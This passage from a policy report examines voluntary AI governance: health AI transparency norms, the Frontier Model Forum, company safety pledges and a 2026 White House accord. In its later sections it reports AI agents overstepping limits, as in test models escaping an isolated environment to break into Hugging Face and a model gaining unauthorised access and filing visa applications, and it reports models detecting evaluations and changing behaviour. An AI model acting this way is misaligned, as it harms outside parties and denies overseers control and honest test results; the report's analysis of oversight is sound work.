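The critics had a stronger case about what might have happened. If a federal rule had required testing at laboratories run by CHAI's members, established companies could have gained influence over which new products reached hospitals, which would have risked entry-barrier capture. But Carpenter and Moss's test requires that the industry actually shifted policy, and the government never adopted such a rule. O'Neill also said he had heard of startups feeling obliged to join, but this is second-hand. A survey of whether hospitals refuse to buy from non-members would be better evidence.

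Microsoft and Amazon left CHAI after the attack, and Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, gave up his seat on the board. Both companies do business with the federal government, so they may have wanted to avoid a quarrel with it. Anderson said no hospital or other care provider left, and that several joined, including Emory and the University of Virginia's health system. CHAI now presents itself mainly as a voice for care providers.

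Fierce Healthcare's *Deputy Secretary O'Neill talks radical transformation of government and AI* reports that O'Neill repeated his objection at a later event. He said companies were free to form groups, but they could also speak to the department directly, and "you don't pay dues to anyone". Direct contact would remove CHAI as an intermediary, but it would not make the department's advice independent of industry. A large company can afford more staff to lobby officials than a startup can, and the public may never learn what companies and officials discussed.

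### The model card and the federal rule

The public counterpart of CHAI's model card was a rule from ONC, the health department's IT office, which certifies the electronic record systems that hospitals and doctors use. HHS's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025) explains that to keep the basic certification, developers had to meet a new standard for decision-support software by the end of 2024. This software includes tools that predict a patient's risk or recommend a treatment. Fox reports that CHAI designed its transparency standards to align with ONC's, so the two covered similar information.

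| | CHAI's model card | ONC's rule, 2025 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Products | Any health AI tool whose vendor fills in a card | Decision-support tools that developers supply with certified record systems |
| Information | Uses, risks, data and test results, described in general terms | 31 items for each predictive tool, on similar subjects |
| Managing risk | Vendor lists the known risks | Developer had to analyse and reduce the risks, and review its information every year |
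| Who can read it | Anyone, once the planned registry opens | Mainly staff who use the record system |
| Who checks | No compulsory outside check | Certification bodies and ONC |
| Penalty | None | Possible loss of certification |

Neither norm set a minimum level of accuracy. A developer could satisfy ONC by disclosing that its sepsis alarm performed badly. The federal rule was stronger because developers had to do more than describe their products and would have lost customers without certification. Certification is legally voluntary, but National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* explains that care providers need certified systems to avoid cuts in their Medicare payments. In 2024, 99% of hospitals and 91% of doctors reported having a certified system.

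CHAI's card has a broader reach in principle because it can cover a tool that a hospital buys separately from its record system. A public registry would also let hospitals compare products before they buy.

In December 2025 ONC proposed to "fully remove" the model card requirements, according to its summary of the proposal, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. The law firm Reed Smith reports that ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. Researchers had had little time to show whether the requirements helped patients, because they had been in force for less than a year. But ONC had a fair point that disclosure achieves nothing if nobody uses the information.

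The American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the requirements, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. Hospitals wanted vendors to keep supplying the information because they would otherwise have to obtain it themselves. The association also asked ONC to keep 13 privacy and security standards that the agency had proposed to drop.

ONC kept the privacy and security standards but not the model card. The final rule came out on 26 October 2026 and takes effect on 28 December. ONC had proposed to remove 34 of its 60 certification standards but removed only 14, so it was willing to retreat on other matters. Landi's *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (2026) reports that the health department expects the whole rule to save more than $1.5 billion in compliance costs. Hospitals may see little of that money. According to Legal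 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026), ONC assumes that developers will spend their savings on innovation rather than on lower prices.

The evidence that the repeal was corrosive capture falls short on the same test as the evidence against CHAI. Developers gain from the repeal, and hospitals and clinicians opposed it, but the administration had promised deregulation across the government and could have repealed the rule for that reason without any pressure from developers. Still, the repeal is hard to reconcile with O'Neill's earlier statement to Politico that the administration supported transparency efforts that help buyers make informed decisions.

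The repeal could weaken CHAI's card, because vendors no longer have to collect most of the card's information for the government. It could also make the card more useful to hospitals that need a standard form. A hospital can make this voluntary norm binding on a vendor by requiring the card in its purchase contract. Large hospitals have the lawyers and bargaining power to do this, but a small clinic may have to accept whatever the vendor offers.

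The change also lets researchers test a voluntary norm without the law behind it. They could record what developers disclose about the same products before and after 28 December, and compare CHAI members with non-members. If members kept disclosing more while others stopped, CHAI's norm might be part of the reason. ONC may return to AI oversight in its next set of rules, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026).

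### FDA and WHO guidance

The FDA has much more legal power than CHAI, but over fewer products. It can keep an AI tool off the market if the tool counts as a medical device, as software that looks for tumours on a scan usually does. It reviews evidence about each such product before sale, whereas vendors report their own evidence on CHAI's model card. The FDA's guidance documents explain how the agency interprets binding laws, but the documents themselves are not binding.

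Software that summarises notes or processes insurance requests generally falls outside the FDA's remit, and CHAI has working groups on both. A 2016 law also exempts some decision-support software from device regulation. One condition is that doctors can review the basis for a recommendation themselves, without relying mainly on the software. The FDA's guidance therefore recommends that developers explain the tool's logic and data. At least those developers who want the exemption will still face some government pressure for transparency after ONC's rule ends.

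AI tools can change after approval, which is a problem for a regulator that reviews products before sale. FDA guidance from December 2024 lets a manufacturer submit a plan for future changes with its application. If the agency approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. CHAI's playbooks cover a later stage, when a hospital has to notice that a tool has stopped working well.

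The FDA has since moved towards lighter regulation. In January 2026 it revised its guidance on decision-support software and said it would not enforce device requirements against some tools that give doctors a single recommendation. Its TEMPO pilot lets participating products initially avoid some FDA requirements. These changes make voluntary norms more important, because more products can be sold without an official review.

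The WHO's guidance is the broadest. Its 2021 report on the ethics of AI for health sets out six principles, including transparency, accountability and fairness, and addresses governments as well as developers and hospitals. These principles overlap with CHAI's five, which are usefulness, fairness, safety, transparency, and security and privacy. The WHO gives more attention than CHAI to patients' autonomy and the effects of AI on society. The WHO cannot fine a company or remove a product from sale, so its guidance is binding only if a government turns it into law.

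In 2024 the WHO published more specific advice on large general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. It recommended that governments require independent audits once such models are widely used in health care, and that the auditors publish results for different groups of patients. CHAI's model card does not require an outside audit, and neither did ONC's rule. The WHO has little influence over American policy here, since the United States left the organisation in January 2026.

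## The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum publishes advice on preventing the most capable AI models from causing severe harm, for example by helping someone to build a biological weapon. It also runs a research fund, and its members have agreed to warn each other about threats. Unlike the Coalition for Health AI, which includes hospitals, the Forum has no customers as members, so no member has a customer's reasons to demand more information from developers.

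### Legal form and membership

The Forum is a non-profit under section 501(c)(6) of the US tax code, the category for trade associations and chambers of commerce. Such bodies may lobby, but the Forum says it does not. Members' fees fund its work. According to its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025), the Forum's revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. If all six members paid equal fees, each would have paid about $500,000 in 2025.

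The Forum's board has one representative from each member. Four of the six board members listed in the annual report work in policy or public affairs, including Anthropic's head of global affairs and OpenAI's head of national security policy. People in such jobs may judge a safety document partly by how lawmakers could use it. That is a conflict of interest, but it is not evidence that they have weakened any document.

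The founders planned to seek outside advice through an advisory board, which Fortune (2023) reported they would set up in the following months. In September 2024 the Frontier Model Forum was still promising a global advisory board, but by September 2026 it had removed the promise from its website, and its list of announcements does not mention such a board.

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page, an applicant must show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. The Forum defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, so a company can qualify without having the best current model. The applicant must also publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing risks, have a review process that can delay or stop a release, and support outside research. It must take part in the Forum's activities and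 help pay for them for at least three years.

Forum members score higher than other companies on the White House pledges. This is weak evidence that membership improved their conduct, because the membership criteria require companies to have safety procedures before they join.

### From workstream to submission

By March 2026 the Forum had workstreams on biology, cybersecurity, nuclear risks, the security of AI systems themselves, and frontier safety frameworks. A frontier safety framework is a company's policy on which capabilities would make a model too dangerous without extra safeguards, and how the company will test for those capabilities.

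In the biology workstream, specialists from member companies met regularly with outside biosafety experts. Their discussions contributed to three issue briefs, short papers that define terms or describe common practice. One, from March 2025, sorts information about biological safety tests into three tiers: what companies should tell the public, what only trusted experts should see, and what should stay private.

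Technical reports cover some of the same subjects at greater length. By 10 September 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page listed 18 issue briefs, five technical reports and five comments to the US government. The order in which documents on a subject appear varies. The Forum wrote to a federal standards agency about the security of AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) in March 2026, then published its own brief on 3 June. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, summarised the brief for a House subcommittee the next day.

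Advice of this kind can become part of a formal standard. *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026) says that the Forum contributes to standards work, and cites a project on managing frontier AI risks at INCITS, a US information technology standards committee. A company that met such a standard could point to it as proof of good practice, regardless of who first suggested its content.

The Forum says it reviews its papers carefully before publication, but its publications page includes no drafts, minutes or votes. Nobody outside the Forum can tell whether a member asked for a stricter passage or had one removed. By contrast, the federal vaccine committee normally debates its recommendations in public, so an observer can see who disagreed and why.

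### Tracing the advice on dangerous capabilities

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) explains how to find out whether a new model could help someone cause a disaster. It followed July and December 2024 briefs on safety tests and a February 2025 brief on danger thresholds. It describes three methods, which a company can use in sequence.

The company first compares the new model with an older one that it has already judged safe. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology tests, the company can usually stop testing. If not, it looks for bottlenecks, the steps that experts believe prevent most people from carrying out an attack. Laboratory skill might be one, so the company tests whether the model can guide a beginner through laboratory work. If the beginner still performs far below expert level with the model's help, that is evidence that the bottleneck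 remains.

If the model overcomes every bottleneck that the experts can identify, the company can test beginners on a harmless simulation of much of the attack and compare those who have the model with those who don't. Suppose 5 of 50 succeed without the model and 15 of 50 succeed with it. The model has then raised the success rate from 10% to 30%, and the company has to decide whether its safeguards are strong enough for a danger of that size.

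The report describes several weaknesses of these methods. Benchmarks often relate only indirectly to real risks, and experts may pick the wrong bottleneck. Two models that each fail a test might pass it together if one is good at ideas and the other at details. A model that fails a test with today's tools may pass it with tools released a few months later. The report therefore suggests leaving a safety margin or treating a result as valid only for a limited time.

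Much of this advice resembles what members had already written for themselves. The report's main example of an intolerable capability is the ability to help people with "basic technical backgrounds" create and deploy weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic's October 2024 policy, which the report links to, used almost the same words.

Members disagreed on how much a model could improve before it needed new tests. Their rules relied on "effective compute", the computing power used in training, adjusted for more efficient methods.

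| Framework | When the company would test again |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Effective compute more than doubles, or a major algorithmic breakthrough |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Effective compute grows sixfold, or after three months of fine-tuning progress |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Effective compute grows fourfold, or after six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements |

A fivefold increase in compute would have required new tests at OpenAI and Anthropic but not under Google's compute rule. This was an obvious difference for a standards body to settle. The Forum's guidance on comparing models says only that many developers may set in advance an amount of improvement or a length of time that triggers fuller testing. All three companies have since revised their frameworks.

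The report also describes two approaches to a model that has reached a dangerous capability, without choosing between them. Some members' frameworks require particular safeguards, while others call for a second assessment of the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. The report adds that any method may be equally valid if it rigorously links evidence to conclusions about safety. A company could hardly break such a norm, and an outside auditor would struggle to check compliance with it.

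### Did the Forum lead its members?

The Forum's report on this subject mostly recorded what its members already did. The Forum described it as a "snapshot" of current practices, mainly those of its members. Many of the examples come from documents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published about their models.

The annual report makes the larger claim that the Forum played "a key role in pioneering" frontier safety frameworks. But in October 2023, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* advised companies to set risk thresholds in advance and commit to specific measures at each one. OpenAI published its first framework that December, and the Forum published its first brief on what a framework should contain in November 2024.

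The Forum may have had more influence on its later members. Amazon and Meta published their frameworks in early 2025, less than a year after they joined, and the membership criteria require published guidelines. However, both companies had promised a group of governments in May 2024 that they would publish frameworks. They made that promise within days of joining the Forum, so the timing cannot show which commitment mattered.

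Recording good practice can still be useful. A new developer can learn from the capability report how to avoid elementary mistakes, such as treating a model's refusal to answer as evidence that it lacks the knowledge. In May 2025, the biology workstream went beyond describing practice and set out what it called an emerging industry consensus on when a model needs closer assessment or stronger safeguards.

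Shared advice had not yet produced uniform reporting by spring 2025. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind disclosed about chemical and biological tests of three models released that spring. Each company gave useful details that the other two left out, and all three had room to improve. The comparison used an outside standard, but the companies published the reports soon after the Forum's March 2025 brief on what to disclose, so it is better evidence of early reporting practice than of the Forum's eventual effect.

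### Information sharing

In March 2025 all six members signed an agreement to exchange information about weaknesses in their models, attempts to steal or manipulate models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. A typical weakness is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards. One that works on one company's model may work on a rival's, but the company that finds it has no commercial reason to tell the rival.

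Competition law also discourages such exchanges. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the Forum spent a year working with members' experts and lawyers to define what they could share. A standing agreement is therefore an achievement, because engineers do not have to consult lawyers about every warning.

It is harder to find out what members have done with the agreement. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) judged that it was unclear how the agreement was being implemented and used. In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* announced that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data on prompts that could serve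 either legitimate research or an attack.

The update gave no numbers and no example of a flaw that a member fixed after a warning. Members have good reason to keep the flaws secret, but they could publish the number of warnings they exchanged and the typical repair time, neither of which would help an attacker.

One reported use of the agreement served the members' commercial interests as well as safety. A blog post called *Frontier Model Forum*, which cites Bloomberg, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began using the Forum in April 2026 to detect Chinese companies that copy their models through distillation, which means training a cheaper model on the answers of a better one. Meserole told Congress that the copy acquires the original's abilities without its safeguards, which is a legitimate safety concern. But the copiers also compete with the members, who would want to stop them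 even if copying posed no danger.

Sharing among companies is also different from reporting to an authority. The Frontier Model Forum's slides *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, which have the same title as its May 2026 brief, define incident reporting as reports that companies must make to regulators within a set time after an incident. The Forum's own agreement is voluntary, so a member that keeps an embarrassing failure to itself breaks no legal duty under it.

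### The AI Safety Fund

The AI Safety Fund, set up in late 2023, pays researchers outside the companies. The Forum's four founders and several philanthropic donors, including Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn, provided its $12 million. The first round gave $4 million to 12 recipients. The second, in November 2025, gave more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients for work on subjects such as biosecurity, cybersecurity and evaluating AI agents.

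The best-known result is the Virology Capabilities Test, by the non-profit SecureBio. It has 322 questions, many with photographs or microscope images, about what to do when a virus experiment goes wrong. A lack of this practical knowledge could hold back an attacker. Safety teams, regulators and academics can all use the test, so the fund has given public authorities a way to check companies' claims. Another grant paid for about 1,000 test prompts on bacterial weapons, but at the end of 2025 their publication still depended on a review of whether they would help an attacker.

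The fund has become less independent of the companies. The Meridian Institute, an outside non-profit, managed it until June 2025, when the institute announced that it was closing. The Forum, whose board consists of AI companies, then took over a fund that pays people to find dangers in those companies' products. The published results show no sign that this has made the research less critical, but a future applicant might hesitate to propose a study that could embarrass a member.

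### Compliance and the agent incidents of 2026

No developer has to join the Forum. xAI and China's DeepSeek are not members, so any agreement among the six leaves out important competitors. The Forum could expand, and it plans to try sharing information with non-members, but it can't compel them to take part.

Members face little more pressure to follow the Forum's advice than outsiders do. As of September 2026, the Forum had published no check on whether any member followed it and no penalty for ignoring it. Even the early Responsible Care programme required members to assess themselves every year. In August 2025 the Forum published a technical report on third-party assessments of AI models, but it has not announced a third-party assessment of whether its members follow its advice.

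Events in July 2026 exposed gaps in this arrangement. Two models that OpenAI was testing in a supposedly isolated environment found a way onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, apparently to look for solutions to their tests. CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* reports that the attacking agent took more than 17,000 actions over several days. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations in three incidents during testing.

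The Forum had published its brief on agent security about a month earlier. In his summary for Congress, Meserole recommended firm controls on the environment in which an agent runs, to limit the damage when the model behaves unpredictably. This advice was relevant because the test environment's isolation failed. He also suggested that no agent in a high-risk role should at the same time have access to private data, exposure to untrusted material and a way to communicate with the outside world. This precaution is mainly for agents that an outsider might hijack, but at Hugging Face no outsider had taken over the agents.

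The break-in doesn't prove that members ignored the brief, because no company could have rebuilt its systems in a month. But *A timeline of developments in AI safety since the attack on Hugging Face* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that industry critics blame many of the year's incidents on the companies' own security lapses. If the critics are right, checking whether companies follow existing papers on good practice would help more than publishing another one.

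By 10 September the Forum had listed no statement, investigation or guidance about the incidents. Its one new brief after OpenAI's disclosure was about AI agents and biological tools. The agreement exists so that members can exchange warnings privately, and they may have done so without outsiders knowing. Hugging Face, the victim, is not a member and had no right to any such warnings.

METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, responded publicly by calling for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with access to the models involved. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR had already documented 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models for that work. Four of the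 Forum's six members were therefore willing to let an outsider examine their failures and publish them, which the Forum itself has not done.

*Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published in October by the British government's AI Security Institute, set out the practices the institute considered most urgent. The institute does not want to make them compulsory, so its advice is no more binding on companies than the Forum's. But the institute could publish without the companies' consent. By then, Forum members OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were planning a separate standards body modelled on FINRA, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

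### Who can overrule the members?

Meserole defends the Forum as a trusted channel through which the public and policymakers can learn what companies know. He argues that recent gains in models' hacking ability followed a trend visible for years, and that officials were surprised because too little information about it reached them. He would strengthen existing channels, since building on trusted relationships is faster than creating new institutions.

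The case for having the Forum is reasonable. Its members have seen dangerous capabilities before anyone else, and they would probably share less if every document went straight to a regulator or a newspaper. Its advice can also change as quickly as the technology. But none of this is a reason for the companies to hold every seat on the board, since a few outside directors could keep the same secrets under the same legal agreements.

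Nobody within the Forum can currently overrule its members. Meserole leads the organisation, but the members' representatives oversee him and their fees fund it. The nuclear industry also controls INPO, but a federal regulator that can close a plant backs INPO's inspectors. No American regulator has comparable powers over a frontier developer that disregards the Forum. An expert interviewed by Fortune in 2023 thought that policymakers, not the companies, had the duty to prevent undue influence. That puts a heavy burden on officials who depend on the companies for information.

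Meserole's testimony also shows that informing policymakers can be hard to distinguish from lobbying them. He told the subcommittee that he would not advocate specific policies, then recommended that policymakers avoid creating entirely new channels, clarify competition and export law, and make a parallel effort against distillation. Testifying before a committee isn't normally lobbying under US disclosure law. Some of his advice may be good, but all of it suits the Forum's members.

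The Forum's choice of subjects also favours its members. It concentrates on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and on advanced cyberattacks. Its criteria require members to acknowledge that frontier models also pose "societal risks", yet it has no workstream on discrimination, deepfakes, job losses or harm to vulnerable users. A small organisation has to specialise, and preventing mass deaths is a sensible priority. Still, most of the dangers it has chosen come from criminals and hostile states misusing a model, while several that it omits can come from ordinary use of the product. Alcohol companies similarly prefer to talk about the few people who misuse alcohol.

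The Forum pays some attention to models that act dangerously by themselves. Its capability report mentions tests for deception, and in January 2026 the Forum published a brief on monitoring the reasoning that models write down as they work. It has not published anything on how fast its members should develop new models. In July, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed an open letter asking the US government to help limit that speed. Competition law would make it hard for the Forum to set such a limit, even if its board agreed.

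## Company pledges to governments, 2023 to 2026

AI developers have also made safety promises at governments' request. Sixteen companies signed a set of commitments to the White House in 2023 and 2024, sixteen signed another at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and six signed an accord with President Trump in September 2026. Breaking these promises carries no legal penalty. However, a government can summon companies that do not belong to the Frontier Model Forum, such as xAI and Nvidia, and ask them in public whether they kept their promises.

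### The 2023 White House commitments

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed the White House commitments in July 2023. Eight more followed in September, and Apple in July 2024. The commitments cover eight subjects. One is red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously. Another is the protection of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without its developer's safeguards.

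The July version applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market. A company that stayed behind the leaders could have signed it without having to do anything. In September the White House changed the wording to cover any model more powerful than the signatory's own best. The White House did not set up any way to monitor what companies did.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and three colleagues used phrases from the commitments to write 30 yes-or-no questions. They looked for evidence of a "yes" in what each company had published up to the end of 2024. Two of them independently scored all 480 combinations of company and question. These two scorers agreed on 363, or 76%, and settled the rest in discussion with the other two.

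Vague wording caused many of the disagreements. The companies had promised to work on "protecting children", which could mean stopping a model from producing images of abuse or limiting how young children use a chatbot. Meta earned this point for partnering with child-protection organisations, although the researchers note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child exploitation.

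The average company scored 53%, or 16 of the 30 points. OpenAI scored highest with 25 (83%) and Apple lowest with 4 (13%), though Apple had signed less than six months before the cut-off. Averaging the published scores separately for Forum members and other companies gives these results:

| Commitment | Questions | Six Forum members | Ten other companies | All 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 100% | 88% | 92% |
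| Report publicly on capabilities, limits and risks | 7 | 81% | 54% | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 4 | 75% | 43% | 55% |
| Share information about risks | 4 | 83% | 35% | 53% |
| Test models by red-teaming | 3 | 67% | 17% | 35% |
| Support work on society's greatest challenges | 3 | 50% | 27% | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 75% | 10% | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 3 | 44% | 10% | 23% |
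| Total | 30 | 74% | 41% | 53% |

The study's summary gives an average score of 17% for protecting model weights because it counts the software company Palantir as zero. The study's tables give Palantir full marks, which raises the average to 23%. Protecting model weights has the lowest score with either figure.

The 92% figure for labelling is too high. Eight of the companies had no models that produced audio or images, so they satisfied all four questions without doing anything. Each received as many points for this as Apple received in total.

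Companies did best on the pledges they had other reasons to keep. All 16 reported what their models could do, which also helps to sell the models. None met the criterion on helping citizens understand the technology.

### Why Forum members scored highest

Each of the six Forum members scored higher than all ten other companies, and the members' average was 34 points higher. This gap doesn't show that joining the Forum improved members' conduct, because the Forum admits only companies that already publish safety guidelines, and nobody had scored its members before they joined.

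Forum members also signed the commitments earlier than most other companies. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the commitments better matched what the July group was already doing. But six of those seven companies are the Forum's members, so comparing early with late signatories is almost the same as comparing members with non-members. The seventh, a startup called Inflection, scored only 37%, though one small company is too little evidence to tell whether early signing or Forum membership mattered.

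The scoring method also accounts for about 3 points of the 34-point gap. These come from a criterion on whether a company belongs to a closed group that shares information about risks, which the researchers credited largely on the basis of Forum membership.

Membership may still have helped. The Forum publishes reports that can help companies keep such promises. Amazon and Meta, which joined in May 2024, scored lower than the four founders, perhaps because the benefits of membership take time, or because the founders were more careful from the start. Most of the evidence is in dated public documents, so researchers could still score Amazon and Meta as of early 2024 and compare their later progress with that of Nvidia and IBM.

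### Is a low score a broken promise?

A zero in this study means the researchers found no public evidence of compliance. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. A company could have fulfilled several of the others privately, and in some cases it may have had no right to disclose information it had shared with a government or another company.

One question in the study is whether a company has a programme to detect employees who might steal its model weights. Two of the 16 companies earned this point. The result would be the same if eight companies had such a programme but only two of them mentioned it publicly. In that case, six of the 14 companies without the point would be keeping their promise.

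Missing evidence is a stronger sign of an unkept promise for some commitments than for others. A reward for reporting flaws works only if outsiders know about it, so a company that advertises no reward probably doesn't offer one. Eight companies scored zero on this commitment. A company may, however, have defences against the theft of its model weights that it doesn't describe in detail, because the details could help a thief. The researchers accept this, but point out that at least one company provided evidence for each question on model weights, so others could probably disclose more.

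The scores can also overstate what a company has done, because the researchers relied on companies' own accounts. A company earns the point for red-teaming whether its testers spent a day or a year on it. The researchers did reject some claims. Meta believed it had shared information about risks by publishing documents about its models, but the researchers gave that point only for sharing information beyond what a company made public. They also rejected Salesforce's claim, which cited its rewards for reporting flaws but did not specify that they covered its AI systems.

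Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report about six months after a pledge, explaining what they did to keep each promise and what they would have done anyway. They praise a page on which Anthropic lists its commitments beside its actions. They also recommend writing different promises for different kinds of company, since a promise to protect model weights makes little sense for a company that mostly uses other people's models.

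### The Seoul commitments

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, signed in Seoul in May 2024, reached well beyond the Forum and the United States. The signatories included xAI, France's Mistral, South Korea's Naver and Samsung, and China's Zhipu, and four more companies joined later. Signatories promised to publish a framework for managing severe risks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

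By the end of 2025, 12 of the 20 companies had published a framework. Anyone can check a company's website for one, so in this case missing disclosure is a breach of the promise. But the companies write the frameworks themselves, so a company can keep the promise by publishing a weak one.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes what such frameworks tend to contain. They cover when a company will test its models, how it will avoid underestimating them and who will oversee the process. Some commitments are much harder to keep. A company may promise not to release a model, or even to stop developing it, if the model becomes dangerous before adequate safeguards are ready, but stopping would put the company at a disadvantage to competitors that continue.

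Anthropic removed its pledge to pause from its own policy in February 2026. It had scored 80% on the White House commitments, so it did not generally neglect its promises. The argument that a careful company that pauses alone may only let a careless one take the lead is reasonable, but it applied equally when Anthropic made the pledge. If a company can withdraw a promise when it becomes hard to keep, the public can't rely on that promise in the situation it was written for.

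Other ratings measure whether companies' safety practices are good enough, and their results are much worse than the White House scores. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, with the help of outside experts, graded seven companies for its AI Safety Index. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI with a C and Google DeepMind with a C−. No company got better than a D for its plans to prevent a catastrophic loss of control over AI.

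The same three developers lead both rankings, but OpenAI's 83% and its C measure different things. Wang's team checked whether a company had done what it promised, while the index also measures whether that was enough. A company can keep most of a modest promise and still be unprepared for a serious danger. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, so it has an interest in low grades. Its expert panel also made many judgements that other experts might dispute.

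### The White House Accord

Trump returned to voluntary pledges in 2026. In June he ordered a voluntary scheme under which the government would examine frontier models before release, according to a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). In August officials described the scheme to a handful of companies but said they would not publish it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia among the companies at the briefing. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports industry concern that companies left out of the briefing would not volunteer for a review they knew little about.

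Secrecy defeats much of the purpose of a voluntary norm. Outsiders can't tell whether a company complies with a text they haven't seen, and smaller developers can't prepare for it. Some details of tests for dangerous abilities need to stay secret, but the government could have published who takes part, when a review happens and what a company can do if it disagrees.

The July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models led to a class-action lawsuit against OpenAI and increased pressure on the whole industry. Anthropic has now reported four cases of unauthorised access by Claude models during tests, and Meta has disclosed a testing incident, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

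On 29 September, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the term he now prefers to "artificial intelligence". The companies promised four layers of protection:

- internal controls that monitor models for dangerous abilities, for example in hacking or biological weapons, and keep them out of systems they should not enter
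- an internal team that checks whether these controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the teams and the auditors and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that putting the measures into law might eventually make sense. Microsoft and Amazon, which belong to the Forum, did not sign.

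The government announced no means of enforcement. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described it as a start.

The Hugging Face case suggests that the internal team will be effective only if it has enough power. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before the break-in. If the report is right, people at the company saw the danger but could not get it to act. The Accord tells companies to "empower" the internal team but does not specify whether the team can stop a test or delay a release.

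In October the administration set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. It began by telling companies to report and immediately correct any rogue behaviour by their models. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) links this to an incident in which an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the task force warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated."

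Such a warning may influence companies even without a law behind it. Microsoft and Amazon left the Coalition for Health AI after a health official attacked it, probably to stay on good terms with the government. But this pressure depends on what officials care about. A company on good terms with the president may have less to fear from a serious failure than an unpopular company has from a small one.

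### The December deadlines

On 3 December 2026 the task force met representatives of the six companies and agreed dates for parts of the Accord, according to a White House statement quoted by CNA (2026). By 31 December each company should form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will introduce internal controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance with the Accord.

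These dates improve on the 2023 commitments by making part of the Accord easy to check. In January a journalist can ask each company to name its auditor, and a company that can't has missed the deadline. In *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, LaCasse calls the deadlines binding but adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one.

Oddly, companies have to hire an auditor a month before they have to settle the standards for their controls. They also write those standards themselves, so an auditor could truthfully report that a company had met a very low standard. Outside certification in the chemical industry had a similar problem, because certifiers checked companies' procedures but didn't set limits on pollution.

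Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that there is no deadline for finishing an audit once the auditor is hired, and that nobody has defined the "critical areas" that the controls must cover. An audit could mean a few days of tests on a finished model or permanent access to the company's systems and staff. The company chooses and pays the auditor, which reports to a committee of the company's board. None of the four layers includes a promise to publish the findings.

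Even a conscientious auditor may struggle to assess an AI model. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* notes that recent models can detect that they are being tested and change their behaviour, and that full access to a model's weights and training records does not solve this. A financial auditor can assume that the accounts will not change in response to the inspection. An AI auditor would also need to study how a model behaves in ordinary use, including its failures, and most of that information belongs to the company.

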